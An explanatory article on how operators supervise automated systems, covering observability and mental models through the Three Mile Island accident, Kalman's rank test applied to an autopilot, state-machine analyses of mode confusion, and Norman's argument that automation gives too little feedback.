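# Observability and operators' mental models in human-automation cooperation

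## What it takes to supervise an automated system

In human-automation cooperation, people share work with machines that can act on their own, such as autopilots, reactor safety systems, cars that keep their own lane and programs that give advice. The machine usually handles moment-to-moment control, while a person watches over it and steps in when something goes wrong. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems, commonly name two conditions for supervising a machine well. The person must be able to see what the machine is doing and must have accurate beliefs about how it behaves. Researchers disagree about how much each condition matters and whether an operator always needs both.

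Both conditions failed one morning in 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. The accident there was the most serious in the history of US commercial nuclear power, and official accounts record what the operators could see and what they believed.

### The valve and the water level

A reactor of this type heats water that circulates in a closed loop. High pressure keeps the water from boiling. A tank on the loop, called the pressurizer, regulates the pressure with a cushion of steam above the water it holds. A relief valve sits on top of the tank.

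The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes how the accident began. At about 4 a.m. on March 28, pumps outside this loop stopped sending the water that carries off the reactor's heat. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in the loop rose, and the relief valve opened to bring it down. The valve should have closed once the pressure had fallen, but it stuck open.

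The control room had an indicator light for this valve. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported in October 1979, found that the light showed only that a signal to close had been sent, so it looked the same whether the valve had closed or jammed open. The operators relied on the light, believed the valve was shut and did not heed other indications. Cooling water escaped through the open valve as steam for more than two hours.

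The operators' training led to a second misreading. An emergency system had started automatically and was pumping 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the loop. The operators had learned to keep the water in the pressurizer at a specified level and to fear "going solid", which means filling the tank completely and losing the steam cushion. When they saw the level rising, they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute.

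The operators at Three Mile Island had no gauge for the water over the reactor core. The vessel around the core is always full in normal operation, so nobody had seen a need for one. Instead, the operators inferred that the core was under water if the water level in the pressurizer was high enough. That inference fails when a valve at the top of the pressurizer is stuck open, as it was during the accident. Pressure drops throughout the loop, water elsewhere in it starts to boil, and the steam pushes water into the pressurizer, so the level there rises while the loop as a whole loses water. The operators later switched off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate, and the core overheated. The President's Commission estimated that the metal casing failed on around 90 percent of the fuel rods. It also concluded that the emergency pumping would have prevented core damage if the operators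 had left it alone, even with the valve stuck open.

Other people in the industry already understood this problem. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, whose reactor, like Three Mile Island's, was made by Babcock & Wilcox. As at Three Mile Island, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency pumping. The plant was running at only 9 percent power, the backup valve in the same line was shut after about 20 minutes, and no serious harm followed. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox then wrote an internal memorandum about what the same event could do at full power. An engineer at another utility analysed the combination of rising level and falling pressure. Neither warning reached the people running Three Mile Island. The plant's emergency procedure did not state that coolant would keep escaping through a stuck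 relief valve until someone closed the backup valve.

A sensor on the valve might have saved the plant, and so might one good lesson on what a rising level with falling pressure means. The commission blamed human, institutional and mechanical failures together, and the accident can't be repeated with only one of them corrected, so we can't know which change would have been enough.

### The main terms, applied to the accident

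The operators were doing supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automatic controller, watches it and intervenes when needed. Automatic systems shut down the reactor, opened the relief valve and started the emergency pumping, and the operators' most consequential act was to override that pumping.

Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, describe what people lose when they move from direct control to supervising automation. A driver who steers by hand learns about the car through the steering, because each correction changes the view ahead and the forces on the wheel. A lane-keeping system may remove the feel of those forces while leaving the view. Automation in paper mills moved operators from the plant floor to control rooms, away from the vibrations, sounds and smells that many of them had relied on. An operator who no longer controls a process directly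 and has lost track of it is "out of the loop". Long periods of monitoring can also erode the skill needed to take over.

Observability is how well an operator can tell from the available feedback what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. The relief valve had poor observability, since the panel looked the same whether the valve was open or shut. (Control theory has a stricter, mathematical property of the same name, which concerns whether anyone could work out a system's internal state from its inputs and outputs over time.)

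A mental model is the set of beliefs about how a system is built and behaves that an operator uses to explain and predict it. Lee and Seppelt describe it as working knowledge of a system's dynamics, structure and the causal relations between its parts. At Three Mile Island, the operators' mental model included the belief that a high pressurizer level meant the core was covered. That belief had worked in normal operation, which is one reason such errors are hard to find before an accident.

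A mental model can include both functional and causal knowledge. Functional knowledge is knowing what a system does under which conditions. An operator who knew the rule "if the level rises while the pressure falls, suspect the relief valve and close the backup valve" would have had the functional knowledge needed that morning. Causal knowledge is knowing which parts and processes produce the behaviour. An operator with causal knowledge would know, for example, that boiling elsewhere in the loop drives water into the pressurizer, or that the light depends on the command sent to the valve and not on the valve's actual position. The rule alone would probably have been enough here. Causal knowledge might have let an operator work out the rule without having met it before, though that would have been hard at four in the morning with alarms sounding.

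A mode is a setting that determines how a system responds to a given input or event. Under automatic control, low pressure in the loop started the emergency pumping at full flow. Once the operators had taken over control of the flow, low pressure no longer restored it to full. This is a weak example of a mode problem, because the operators knew that they had cut the flow. Mode problems proper arise when a system changes mode without the operator noticing, as cockpit automation can. Mode awareness therefore means knowing the current mode, its targets and the next mode change.

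An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its operator did not expect. The jammed valve fits this definition, but it is unusual because the operators did not know about the jam for more than two hours.

Situation awareness covers perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. The operators correctly perceived that the level was rising, but they took this as a sign of too much water and expected the pressurizer to fill, when in fact the core was about to run dry. They were already watching a working instrument, so making it brighter or larger would not have helped them.

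### Data that operators can use in time

The operators at Three Mile Island had plenty of data, but much of it was hard to use. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, according to the President's Commission, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The printer that logged the alarms fell far behind events and at one point jammed, losing part of the record. Several instruments also went off their scales, so their readings were missing.

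The plant also had a special recorder that Babcock & Wilcox had installed temporarily for the start-up and never removed. It preserved a large amount of information that investigators later found useful. But measurements that are ample for an investigator with months to spend can be nearly worthless to a crew with minutes. Observability, in the sense used for operators, concerns what the crew can use. That depends on where a reading appears, how much else competes with it, how late it arrives and whether the operator can connect it with the question at hand.

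Observability and mental models are hard to separate here. The crew on duty could read both the falling pressure and the rising level, which together pointed to a leak at the top of the pressurizer. Someone with the right mental model would have seen strong evidence of a leak, but the crew took the rising level as a reason to pump less. How observable a system is therefore depends partly on what its operators know, and an experiment that changes a display without accounting for participants' knowledge may find a benefit in one group and none in another.

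### Two opposite meanings of transparency

Much of the research on giving operators a better view is described as research on "transparency", a word engineers use with two opposite meanings. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) call these "seeing-into" and "seeing-through" in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*.

Human factors researchers call automation transparent when the operator can observe its responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities, inner workings, performance and effects. Engineers who work on the remote operation of machines, computer networks and mobile communications call a technology transparent when it works so smoothly that users seem to deal directly with their task and don't notice the technology. For example, a telephone network is transparent to engineers if the caller never thinks about it. Designers therefore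 add information about the machine to achieve the first kind of transparency and remove it to achieve the second.

To end the confusion, Skraaning and colleagues propose "apparency" for the seeing-into sense, a word they credit to Sheridan and Verplank in 1978. The word has some appeal, but "transparency" is the established term in studies of operators. From here on, "transparency" has its human factors meaning, and "seeing-through design" refers to the other sense.

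The relief-valve light was meant to let operators see what was happening in the plant. In practice, they treated the light as if it showed the valve itself, and they stopped thinking about the circuit between the two until the valve jammed.

### What counts as good cooperation

Experiments on these questions measure several things. The most direct is task performance, such as whether the crew kept the plant within limits, how fast a pilot corrected the flight path, or how many targets a robot team found. Another is failure detection, meaning whether and how soon the operator noticed that the automation had gone wrong. This must be measured separately because, with a reliable system, task performance can stay excellent for hours after the operator has stopped watching.

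Lee and Seppelt define reliance as the degree to which operators depend on automation to perform a function. Operators err when they rely on automation where it performs poorly and when they leave its abilities unused. For systems that give advice, these errors can be measured by the hit rate, which is the share of correct advice that a person accepts, and the correct rejection rate, which is the share of wrong advice that the person rejects.

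Suppose a program answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Someone who accepts every answer gets 80 right, with a hit rate of 100 percent and a correct rejection rate of zero. Someone who accepts 90 percent of the correct answers and rejects half of the wrong ones gets 72 plus 10, or 82, right. If the hit rate drops to 85 percent, the total is 78, which is worse than accepting everything. An explanation that makes people more sceptical can therefore raise their correct rejection rate but leave them with fewer right answers.

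Workload, the effort that a job demands, matters because attending to the automation leaves operators less attention for everything else. Lee and Seppelt describe "clumsy automation", which makes easy tasks easier and hard ones harder, so average workload can be misleading. For example, a flight management system, the computer that steers an airliner along its programmed route, reduces pilots' work in level flight but adds programming in the minutes before landing, when they are already busy.

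Transparency can affect one measure without affecting another. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of one prominent scheme for transparent displays, covering task performance, workload, trust and situation awareness. In one of those tests, a 2020 robot-supervision experiment by Guznov and colleagues, transparency had a large effect on some components of workload but no effect on situation awareness. Anyone who claims that transparency "works" therefore has to specify the measure.

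Operators' own reports of how well they understand a system are easy to collect, but they cannot replace any of this, because operators judge their understanding with the same mental model that may be wrong. If someone had asked the crew at Three Mile Island during the first hour whether the relief valve was shut, they would have said yes with some confidence.

Ratings of trust have a similar weakness. Lee and Seppelt note that trust often changes more slowly than the automation's performance and sometimes responds to the colours and layout of the interface. Researchers want trust to be calibrated, meaning that it matches what the automation can do, but a rating of trust alone does not show whether it does. A better test of understanding is to ask operators what the system is doing now or will do next, and to score their answers against what it does.

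### Four views of what operators need

One view is that automation gives operators too little feedback, and that designers should show more of what it is doing, why, and what it is about to do. A second is that feedback is of little use to people who cannot interpret it, so operators must learn how the system works. A third is that designers should build the working principles of the process into the display, so that operators can see relations they would otherwise have to remember or calculate. A fourth is that designers should keep automation out of sight wherever it is reliable enough, so that operators can attend to other things.

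Three Mile Island offers some support for each of these positions. A valve-position sensor and a gauge for the water over the core would have given operators better feedback, and they could have been taught a lesson drawn from Davis-Besse. A display that plotted pressure and temperature against the boiling point of water would have shown them the boiling even though they were not looking for it. Advocates of unobtrusive automation can cite the emergency pumping, which was working correctly until people intervened, but the relief valve that stuck open was also automatic, which supports their opponents.

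The disagreement rests on a few questions that experiments can address. One is whether additional feedback improves performance or mainly gives operators more to read, and whether the benefit depends on what they already know. Another is whether functional knowledge is enough, or whether people need causal knowledge to handle failures that no instructor foresaw. It is also uncertain how well a display can provide the model once a plant leaves the conditions its designers anticipated. For automation that stays out of sight, the questions are how reliable it must be and how an operator who has never had to think about it will manage when it fails.

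## Two formal models of how an operator loses track of a machine

Researchers can determine mathematically whether a display gives even a perfect observer enough information to tell what a machine is doing. This settles a narrow part of the dispute over feedback and understanding. They use control theory for quantities that vary smoothly, such as a bank angle or a water level, and state machines for machines that jump between modes. With state machines, they can also model what an operator believes and compare it with what the machine does.

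### Kalman's rank test

Control theorists describe a system by its state, a list of numbers that, together with any later inputs, determines everything the system will do. An observer usually sees only some of these numbers, or combinations of them. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, call a state unobservable if it produces exactly the same outputs as the zero state, whatever the inputs. A system has formal observability if its only unobservable state is zero. Anyone who records such a system's inputs and outputs over a stretch of time can work out the state it started in.

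Linear systems have a simple test for observability. Suppose the state is a vector s of n numbers that changes according to s′ = As, where the prime means "rate of change", and the display shows Cs. The display then changes at the rate CAs, and that rate changes at the rate CA²s. Each rate gives more equations for the same n unknowns. Stacking the rows of C, CA and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ forms the observability matrix. Further rates of change add nothing, because their rows are combinations of earlier ones. If the matrix has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are independent of one another, the equations have only one solution. If the rank is lower, some differences between states never reach the display. *On the Popov-Belevitch-Hautus tests for functional observability and output controllability* (2024) attributes the test to Rudolf Kalman.

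Consider an autopilot that holds an aircraft's wings level against a fuel imbalance, a simplified version of a real incident in which an autopilot compensated for a fuel leak. Three numbers describe the state:

- x is the bank angle in degrees, with x′ = −2x − z + d.
- z is the correction that the autopilot has accumulated from past bank errors, with z′ = x.
- d is the rolling tendency that the imbalance causes, in degrees per second, with d′ = 0 because the imbalance stays constant.

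The autopilot's command to the control wheel is u = −2x − z, so the first equation can be written as x′ = u + d. The wheel and the fuel together change the bank angle.

Suppose the pilot sees only the bank angle, so C is (1, 0, 0). The rows of A are (−2, −1, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0), and the multiplication gives an observability matrix with these rows:

- C = (1, 0, 0)
- CA = (−2, −1, 1)
- CA² = (3, 2, −2)

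The last row equals minus the first row minus twice the second, so the rank is 2 and the system fails the test. The entries for z and d are always equal and opposite, so z and d affect the bank angle only through their difference. Adding 5 to both would change nothing the pilot sees, now or later, so the pilot cannot recover d.

In a balanced aircraft flying level, all three numbers are zero and the wheel is centred. If the imbalance is 5 instead, the aircraft starts to bank, and the autopilot accumulates correction until z is also 5 and cancels the imbalance. The wings are then level again, but the wheel is held over by 5 units. The bank angle was the only sign of the imbalance on the display, and it now reads the same as in the balanced aircraft. The autopilot will keep the wings level until it runs out of wheel travel or someone disconnects it. If the wheel then returns to centre, the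 aircraft begins to roll at 5 degrees per second.

A simpler autopilot, without the accumulated correction, would make the fault visible. Its command would be u = −2x, and the aircraft would settle at a bank of 2.5 degrees, where the wheel offsets the fuel imbalance. That system passes the rank test because the remaining bank reveals the imbalance.

An attentive pilot might catch the fault as it developed. A sudden imbalance would tip the wings for a few seconds before the autopilot levelled them. A slow leak would barely tip them. If d grows by 0.01 each second, this autopilot holds the bank at about 0.01 degrees.

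Displaying the wheel command as well adds the row (−2, −1, 0). Subtracting this from (−2, −1, 1) leaves (0, 0, 1), which is d by itself, and the rank rises to 3. The pilot can detect d without the algebra, because if the wings are level and the wheel is well over to one side, something must be rolling the aircraft towards the other.

The wheel command alone gives rank 3, which passes the test. But to work out d, a pilot who saw only the command would have to judge how fast it was changing and how fast that rate was changing. The test therefore doesn't distinguish a display that shows the fault at a glance from one that requires the pilot to infer it this way.

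### What the rank test leaves out

Failing the test is strong evidence, because if the rank is too low, no amount of training or vigilance will let the pilot work out the missing quantity from that display. The pilot has to look elsewhere, such as at the fuel gauges. A pass shows only that an ideal observer could recover the state, so it is much weaker evidence.

Real operators also rarely need the whole state. In *Trust-Based User-Interface Design for Human-Automation Systems*, Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues (2020) adapted the test to display design. They treat the display as the matrix C and the user as a special kind of observer, and require only that the user can reconstruct the quantities relevant to a given task. In one example, a robot moving along a line must stay above a minimum speed. Displaying its position is enough, because the user can see how fast the position changes, but displaying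 only its acceleration is not, because the same acceleration is compatible with any speed. Among the displays that pass, they choose the one with the fewest readings, and they require more information for users who trust the automation less.

Under this approach, whether the autopilot's display is sufficient depends on what the designer thinks the pilot's task is. The bank angle is enough if the task is to keep the wings level, but not if it includes noticing that something is wrong with the aircraft. A designer who trusts the autopilot may well choose the narrower task.

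Vinod and colleagues explicitly assume that the user can make sense of whatever the display shows, including its successive rates of change, and that the automation does its own job correctly. The first assumption is a strong one. The operators at Three Mile Island read the rising water level correctly but misunderstood what it meant. The rank test counts a reading in full whether or not anyone understands it.

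The continuous version of the test assumes an unbroken record, but people glance at instruments and look away. Dahleh and colleagues give an example in which an observer samples the position of an oscillating particle at fixed intervals. If the interval is a whole multiple of half the oscillation period, the observer can never work out the velocity from the samples, although continuous viewing would reveal it. Few operators would sample at exactly such intervals, but the example shows that the same gauge can be adequate for someone who watches it continuously and inadequate for someone who checks it now and then. The test also has no time limit, so a crew may have enough information to identify a fault eventually and still run out of time.

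### Comparing the machine with the user's beliefs

For machines with distinct modes, Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a method that can represent an operator's false belief, which the rank test cannot do. It uses state machines, which describe a system by listing its possible states, the events that can occur and the state each event leads to.

The method needs a state machine for the real equipment, an account of what the interface shows in each state, and a second state machine, the user model, for what the operator believes. The analyst also decides which states the operator has to tell apart to do the job. The two state machines then run side by side. Every event changes the state of the real machine, but the user model changes only in response to what the operator does or can see on the interface. At each step the analyst compares them and looks for three kinds of mismatch:

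- In an error state, the user model places the machine in one condition when it is in another that matters for the task.
- In a blocking state, the operator could trigger a change in the machine that the user model does not include.
- In an augmenting state, the user model includes a change that the machine will not make.

The autothrottle of the Boeing 737-300, which sets engine thrust automatically, is simple enough to analyze by hand. Sarter and Woods (1993) describe its behavior on the runway in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. At the start of the takeoff, it moves the throttles to takeoff thrust, and the display shows "N1", the name of the target engine speed. Below 64 knots, a pilot abandoning the takeoff has to pull the throttles back and disconnect the autothrottle, or it will advance them again. From 64 knots, the display shows "THR HOLD" (throttle hold), and the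 pilot can move the throttles manually.

| State during the takeoff roll | If the pilot pulls the throttles back | If the pilot disconnects the autothrottle | When speed reaches 64 knots |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | They advance again | Changes to OFF | Changes to THR HOLD |
| THR HOLD | They stay back | Changes to OFF | Already reached |
| OFF | They stay back | No change | No change |

The change from N1 to THR HOLD happens without any action by the pilot, who is then busy steering and watching the runway.

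Suppose the display showed the single word "TAKEOFF" in both N1 and THR HOLD. (The real aircraft shows them separately.) A pilot who knew the table by heart and had to abandon the takeoff at around 60 knots could not tell from the display whether the throttles would stay back. The pilot's user model is correct, and more training about the autothrottle would not make the display less ambiguous. The pilot could check the airspeed, if there was time. Or the airline could teach its pilots to disconnect the autothrottle whenever they abandon a takeoff, which works in both states, so they would not need to tell the states apart for this task.

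A pilot with the real display can still lose track of the machine if the pilot believes that the throttles stay wherever a hand puts them throughout the takeoff. This pilot's user model has merged the two states. At 40 knots the display correctly shows N1, and the pilot reads it correctly. The system is already in an augmenting state, because the pilot expects to be able to set the thrust by hand and the machine will not allow it. The pilot pulls the throttles back and reaches for the brakes. The autothrottle then advances the throttles, and the pair is in an error state because the pilot believes the engines are at idle while they are returning to takeoff thrust. A brighter display would not have prevented this. The mistake is realistic, since 16 of the 20 airline pilots whom Sarter and Woods questioned left out the disconnection.

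The opposite mistake does little harm. A pilot who thinks the throttles will stay back only once the autothrottle is off is in a blocking state above 64 knots, unaware of an option that the machine offers. As a result, the pilot presses one button unnecessarily. The method finds mismatches, but someone who knows the work still has to judge which are dangerous.

### A real display that merged two states

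Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, describe how Degani experienced the display version of this problem while driving. Degani set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour on a rainy highway and later, as the traffic sped up, pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60. The cruise control remained engaged, but nothing in the car indicated this, and after about 10 miles Degani had forgotten about it. On the exit ramp, Degani released the pedal and expected the car to keep slowing down. Just below 40, the cruise control took over and the car surged into an intersection, which was luckily empty.

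The controls looked the same whether the cruise control was switched on with no speed set or engaged and temporarily overridden by the pedal. The car would go on slowing in the first condition but not in the second. Andre and Degani conclude that even a driver with a complete and accurate model of the system could not have predicted from the interface which would happen.

This conclusion depends on a rule Andre and Degani chose, that a driver should be able to tell the machine's state from the display without having to remember earlier actions. Kalman's test instead allows the observer to use the whole history of inputs and outputs, and anyone who had logged Degani's button presses would have known that the cruise control was engaged. For a person who has been driving for 10 miles in traffic, Andre and Degani's rule seems more sensible.

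### How model checking finds mismatches

A person can compare state machines by hand when there are only three states. Real autopilots have far too many states for that, so researchers use model checking, in which a program explores every state the system can reach and tests whether a rule holds in each one. If the rule fails, the program prints the sequence of events that led to the failure.

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, applied model checking to an incident from a NASA simulator study of 22 airline crews. A crew flying a simulated MD-88 airliner had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain entered that altitude, which armed a function called altitude capture, so the autopilot was due to level off there. At 4,000 feet the captain selected a different way of controlling the climb. Three seconds later the aircraft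 was close enough to its target for the autopilot to enter a separate levelling-off mode, which disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to adjust the rate of climb, which cancelled the levelling-off mode. Because altitude capture was no longer armed, the aircraft would now climb without limit. The captain noticed at 5,000 feet, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500.

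Rushby's version of the autopilot has two variables, which record which of four modes is controlling the climb and whether altitude capture is armed. The user model has one, which records whether the pilot expects the aircraft to level off. It assumes the pilot holds a simple and reasonable belief that altitude capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it. The pilot should expect a level-off exactly when the autopilot has capture armed or is already levelling off. Together the variables allow at most 16 combinations, and the program soon found a sequence that broke this rule. The rule is broken if the pilot arms capture, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot then changes the climb mode.

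The NASA crew ran into this problem because an adjustment happened to fall within a particular few seconds. A simulator study covers a small fraction of the possible sequences, so it could easily have missed this one. Rushby argues from experience with computer hardware that an exhaustive search of a simplified model usually finds more faults than a partial test of the real system. But with a simplified model, a search that found no faults would not have proved the design safe, and Rushby did not know whether the description matched the real MD-88 autopilot.

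Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, review what such searches have found in other equipment:

- In an infusion pump, which delivers medicine into a vein, pressing a function key could replace the message that showed that medicine was flowing.
- In the Airbus A320, a search reproduced a known problem with an older version of the system that protects the aircraft's speed.
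- In a telephone system, a caller who had learned to put people on hold could not do so with an emergency operator, and so could not pass on the operator's advice to someone waiting on the other line.
- In an electric wheelchair, a search of the control system turned up several potential mode confusions.

People already knew about the problems in the two aviation cases, the MD-88 and the A320. These cases show that the technique can detect real faults, but they are weaker evidence that it would have caught them before the aircraft entered service. The pump analysis used no user model, so it established that the display could fail to show an infusion in progress, but not whether this would mislead a nurse.

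### Who supplies the user model?

Each added variable multiplies the number of states, which limits the size of the systems these searches can handle. Continuous quantities are harder still, and Bolton and colleagues put the limit for the techniques of their time at about half a dozen. Researchers can get around some of these limits by pairing methods, as Gelman, Feigh and Rushby did in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (2013). A harder problem is that the modeler has to write down what the operator believes but cannot observe those beliefs directly. A state machine also lacks the flaws of people's mental models, which the psychologist Donald Norman, cited by Bolton and colleagues, considered incomplete, unstable and hard for their owners to "run".

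Rushby answers that the analyst only needs to test plausible beliefs, such as those a reader would take from the training manual, because the aim is to find designs that make errors likely. The analyst doesn't need to know what any particular pilot believes. This works well for natural, widely shared assumptions. It will miss unusual beliefs that nobody on the design team thought of, and these are hard to rule out when operators have learned the system partly from colleagues and partly from experience.

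Denis Javaux tried to generate more realistic errors. According to Bolton and colleagues, he began with a model of everything a pilot needs to know and let the rarely used parts decay, on the theory that people forget what they seldom practise. The resulting models led to mode confusion in unusual conditions.

Heymann and Degani worked in the opposite direction. Their procedure starts from the real machine and merges states wherever doing so cannot mislead the operator about anything that matters for the task. The resulting model specifies what the operator has to know and what the interface has to show. For a pilot who may have to abandon a takeoff in the 737, THR HOLD and OFF can merge, since the throttles stay back in both, but N1 has to remain separate. The pilot therefore needs only two states, one in which the throttles stay back after being pulled back and one in which they don't.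 This gives the pilot functional knowledge but doesn't explain why the autothrottle behaves as it does. The procedure also doesn't guarantee that pilots will learn the distinction or remember it at 40 knots.

Learning a model from data might replace the guesswork. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, used active automata learning, in which a program feeds sequences of inputs to a system and records the responses. The program builds a state machine by treating two input histories as the same state if the system responds identically after both. It then tests the machine on random sequences and revises it when a prediction is wrong. The system was a simulated driver following another car, built with ACT-R, a computer model of human perception, memory and decision. With the gap to the car ahead divided into four levels, the learned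 model had 13 states and 52 transitions. The researchers then used it to compute when an automatic controller should leave the driver alone, give a warning or brake.

The study does not yet provide the user model that Degani and Heymann's method needs, which must describe what the driver thinks the automation will do. Its 13 states describe how a driver responds to traffic. The data also came from a simulation, which the program could query as often as necessary. To learn a person's beliefs in the same way, a researcher would have to ask for many predictions about what the machine will do next, and a working pilot would have the patience to answer only a limited number. Sarter and Woods used a short version of this method. At chosen points in a simulated flight, they asked pilots what they expected the automation to do and compared the answers with the machine's behavior.

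## The view that automation gives too little feedback

The autopilot in the rank-test example, which hid a fuel imbalance by holding the wings level, had a real counterpart. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, used that incident and two others to argue that inadequate feedback was to blame, rather than "overautomation". Norman agreed with the critics that automation can take people out of the loop, erode their skills and fail when they most need it. In his view, the machines did their normal work well but gave operators so little feedback along the way that nobody was ready when conditions went beyond what the machines could handle.

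Norman thought the automation of the time was at an awkward level of intelligence. It could take over a person's job, but it couldn't deal with every abnormality or keep people informed as a colleague would. Norman thought making it either simpler or smarter would be an improvement. Norman also explained why designers leave feedback out. An engineer who has to build a device that controls something is finished once it does so. The device works just as well without reporting anything to a person, so feedback seems optional until the device fails.

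### Two autopilots that hid a problem

A captain reported the fuel leak to NASA's safety reporting system in 1987. The three-engine aircraft had just levelled off at 35,000 feet. The second officer, who managed the fuel, was feeding all three engines from tank 2 but saw the level in tank 3 dropping. The captain sent the second officer to the cabin to look at the wing, and meanwhile noticed that the control wheel had turned to the right. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft tended to roll. The second officer returned and reported fuel streaming off the wing. By then the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the position of the wheel had been the only sign that the autopilot was correcting for it.

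The other autopilot was flying a China Airlines Boeing 747 over the Pacific in February 1985 when the outer right engine lost power. In Norman's telling, the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and the crew then had too little time to find the cause before the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet. But the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) shows that the crew knew about the engine. The flight engineer had told the captain that it had failed and was trying to restart it.

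The captain did not know how hard the autopilot was working to keep the aircraft straight. It could not use the rudder, which pilots normally use against uneven thrust, so it turned the control wheel further and further to the left. It could turn the wheel by 22.9 degrees at most. The flight recorder preserved what happened:

| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:40 | 7° left | about 2° left |
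| 10:13:10 | 20° left | about 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left (the limit) | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | at the limit | wings level |
| 10:14:33 | near the limit | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | captain disconnects the autopilot | 64° right |

For the first minute the bank angle hardly changed, while the autopilot went from using less than a third of its available control to using all of it. It could then no longer hold the right wing up. The aircraft was already far out of control when the captain took over, became disoriented in cloud and regained stable flight only at about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

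The NTSB agreed that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control. But it named the captain's preoccupation with the engine trouble and failure to monitor the flight instruments as the probable cause, and it found that the crew had had more than enough time to react. It also thought that an experienced 747 captain should have known that the autopilot could not control the rudder, which gives some support to those who stress operators' knowledge.

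The captain's training had called for disconnecting the autopilot after an engine failure, and the investigators believed that flying by hand would have made the growing imbalance hard to miss. This seems to support using less automation, at least for those few minutes, but it also supports giving more feedback, because the pilot would have had to make each correction personally. In this case, the two diagnoses that Norman contrasted lead to much the same advice.

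### The silent captain and the talking first officer

Norman's remaining incident involved no automation. In 1979, as a commuter aircraft was coming in to land on Cape Cod, Massachusetts, the first officer told the captain that the approach was too low. The captain did not answer. He was the president of the airline, had just hired the first officer, often flew low and hardly ever answered such calls. This time he was incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack, and the first officer did not realise it. The crash killed the captain and seriously injured the first officer and six passengers.

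Silence from a captain who normally replied would have been a warning, but this captain normally did not reply, so the silence meant nothing. Similarly, if an autopilot gives no report either when its job is easy or when it is close to its limit, its crew cannot tell from its silence which is the case.

The incident shows that missing feedback can cause an accident even without automation. It does not rule out that automation adds dangers of its own, and the first officer was under social pressure that an autopilot would not create.

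Norman compared the two kinds of partner in a thought experiment. A captain hands control to the autopilot in one version and to the first officer in the other. From the captain's point of view, something else is flying the aircraft in both. Fuel then starts to leak. The autopilot corrects for it, and the crew finds out by chance. The first officer, Norman supposed, would soon remark, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more," and the captain would start looking for a reason. In the real fuel leak, the second officer did not understand the odd gauge reading either, but mentioning it was enough to start the search.

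The comparison depends on a first officer who talks, but the Cape Cod captain was a human pilot who reported nothing. Real crews can also be slow to notice trouble in each other. Norman cites a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the "ground", and the other crew member needed between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem. Norman planned to run both versions of the thought experiment in a simulator, but the paper includes no results. The talking first officer is therefore a standard for designers to aim at, but weak evidence about how human crews perform.

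### Why more autonomy calls for more feedback

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, took up Norman's argument with evidence from simulator studies, surveys and incident reports. They concluded that crews usually discover they have misunderstood the automation when the aircraft behaves unexpectedly, such as by flying through the altitude where they expected it to level off, and seldom from the displays. By then there may be little time to recover.

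In their account, such surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, the user's mental model has gaps and the feedback is weak. Even these advocates of feedback, then, give mental models a share of the blame. (Studies of airline pilots have since tried to separate the two.)

They want feedback to grow with autonomy because surprises are linked to actions the operator didn't instruct. If a machine does only what its operator has just told it to do, the operator can usually tell what it is doing by remembering the command. But a flight management system can change modes long after the pilot's last entry, depending on altitude, speed and its own logic, so the display has to show the pilot what the system is doing. Norman pointed out that this rule has a limit, since equipment that never failed and could handle every situation would need no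 operator, and so no feedback.

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, say that designers must build in observability and directability from the beginning. Directability is how easily an operator can redirect an automated system.

Seeing a problem is of little use to operators who can't do much about it. Many systems only let them leave the whole job to the machine or take all of it back, often while the situation is getting worse. Woods and Sarter compare this to a colleague who says "either you do it or I'll do it". The China Airlines captain did have a middle course, since the training manual advised pilots to trim the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred, and only then to disconnect the autopilot. Trimming would have taken much of the load off the autopilot while it was still flying, but the captain had to notice the load first.

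### The machine as a team member

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, compared automation with a human team in more detail. People who work together have a largely unspoken agreement to keep one another informed, clear up misunderstandings and give notice if they are about to drop out. The China Airlines autopilot reached its limit without such notice.

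Several of the ten challenges relate to feedback. Automation should be predictable and directable, and it should make its targets, capacities, intentions and upcoming actions obvious to the people supervising it. It should help direct their attention to what matters. It should also limit the time and effort people spend on coordination, which includes exchanging signals and checking on each other. These demands can conflict. A system that adapts to its operator's style may save effort but become harder to predict, and every report an operator has to read adds to the work of coordination.

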